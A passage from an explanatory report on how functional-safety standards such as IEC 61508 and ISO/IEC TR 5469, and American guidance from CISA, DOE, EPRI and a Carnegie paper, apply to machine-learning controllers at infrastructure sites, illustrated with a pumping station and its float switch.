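Functional-safety standards set requirements for safety functions, whether or not the software involved is AI. IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a regulator, law or contract requires it. At the pumping station it would apply to the float switch, which has to meet the failure-rate band for its safety integrity level (SIL). The standard also requires engineers to specify what the software in a safety function must do, turn that specification into a design, and verify each part of the design against the specification.

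A trained network fits this process poorly because a reviewer can't trace a requirement through several million fitted weights as they could through a few pages of rules. Engineers can still write requirements for the network and test its outputs. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers software inside a safety function, so it doesn't prevent an operator from using a learned controller when a conventional float switch performs the safety function.

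ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with machine learning more directly. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The pumping station is an example of the second case, as are the Yokogawa controllers, which run beneath existing interlocks.

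The report also distinguishes AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI isolated well enough to have no effect on it. A controller that keeps the tank fuller affects the float switch indirectly by making it act more often. Engineers should therefore estimate the demand rate on the switch for each candidate controller, even if the controller is not part of the switch.

The report also sorts AI technology by how well existing methods can assure its safety. Some AI software is simple enough for engineers to develop under existing safety standards. Some needs additional methods to cover gaps in those standards, and for some no adequate methods are known. The case for accepting a small network with a proof over its whole input range is stronger than the case for a large one that has only passed tests.

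ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. Further parts are meant to provide guidance and examples. The specification was still in development in 2025, so an operator should check that a part has been published before citing it in a contract. Following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only harmonised European standards do that.

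### American guidance and tools

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is advisory. It recommends that operators understand the risks of AI, justify its use in the plant, set up governance and testing, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms in place. It also recommends that they consider whether established technology would meet the need before they choose AI, which comes closer to naming a baseline than the AI Act does. That comparison is sensible before activation, but the guidance gives no method for it and doesn't recommend repeating it in service.

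The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built a test platform called Mjölnir. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, utilities, grid operators and suppliers can upload AI models and attack them. The platform measures how easily an attacker can manipulate each model or extract information from it, and the department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons between models". These comparisons are a form of ranking, but they cover only security and only compare AI models with each other.

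An operator could run the same test on conventional controllers. If an attacker makes the level sensor read 2 metres when the tank is at 3.6, the conventional controller may stop the pumps just as the learned one does. The weakness is then in the sensor connection, and changing the controller won't fix it. If only the learned controller stops the pumps, the test has shown a real difference between the two.

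EPRI, an American research organisation for the electricity industry, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help utilities assess AI before they use it in operations. T&D World, a trade magazine, reports that it will produce three things:

- a framework that describes failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails
- templates in which suppliers and utilities document the risks of a system
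- an open-source assessment toolkit, with more demanding checks for some uses than for others.

More than 25 organisations have joined the initiative as founding members, including utilities, Microsoft, Nvidia and NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Common templates would make it easier for a utility to compare two suppliers. They would be more useful if they required each supplier to state which conventional controller it had tested against, who tuned that controller and for how long. Many of the members sell or want to use AI, so outside reviewers should be able to check the thresholds the initiative chooses.

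In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations are not binding.

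One argument for acting now is that AI will gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course, and that fixing problems later may be too expensive. The pace is uncertain, but this could plausibly happen at a single pumping station. If the operator stops maintaining the existing control rules and the engineer who understands them retires, returning to conventional control could take months. Regular comparisons with the machine-learning controller would keep the rules in working order, although an operator under pressure to cut costs may see the engineer's salary as an easy saving.
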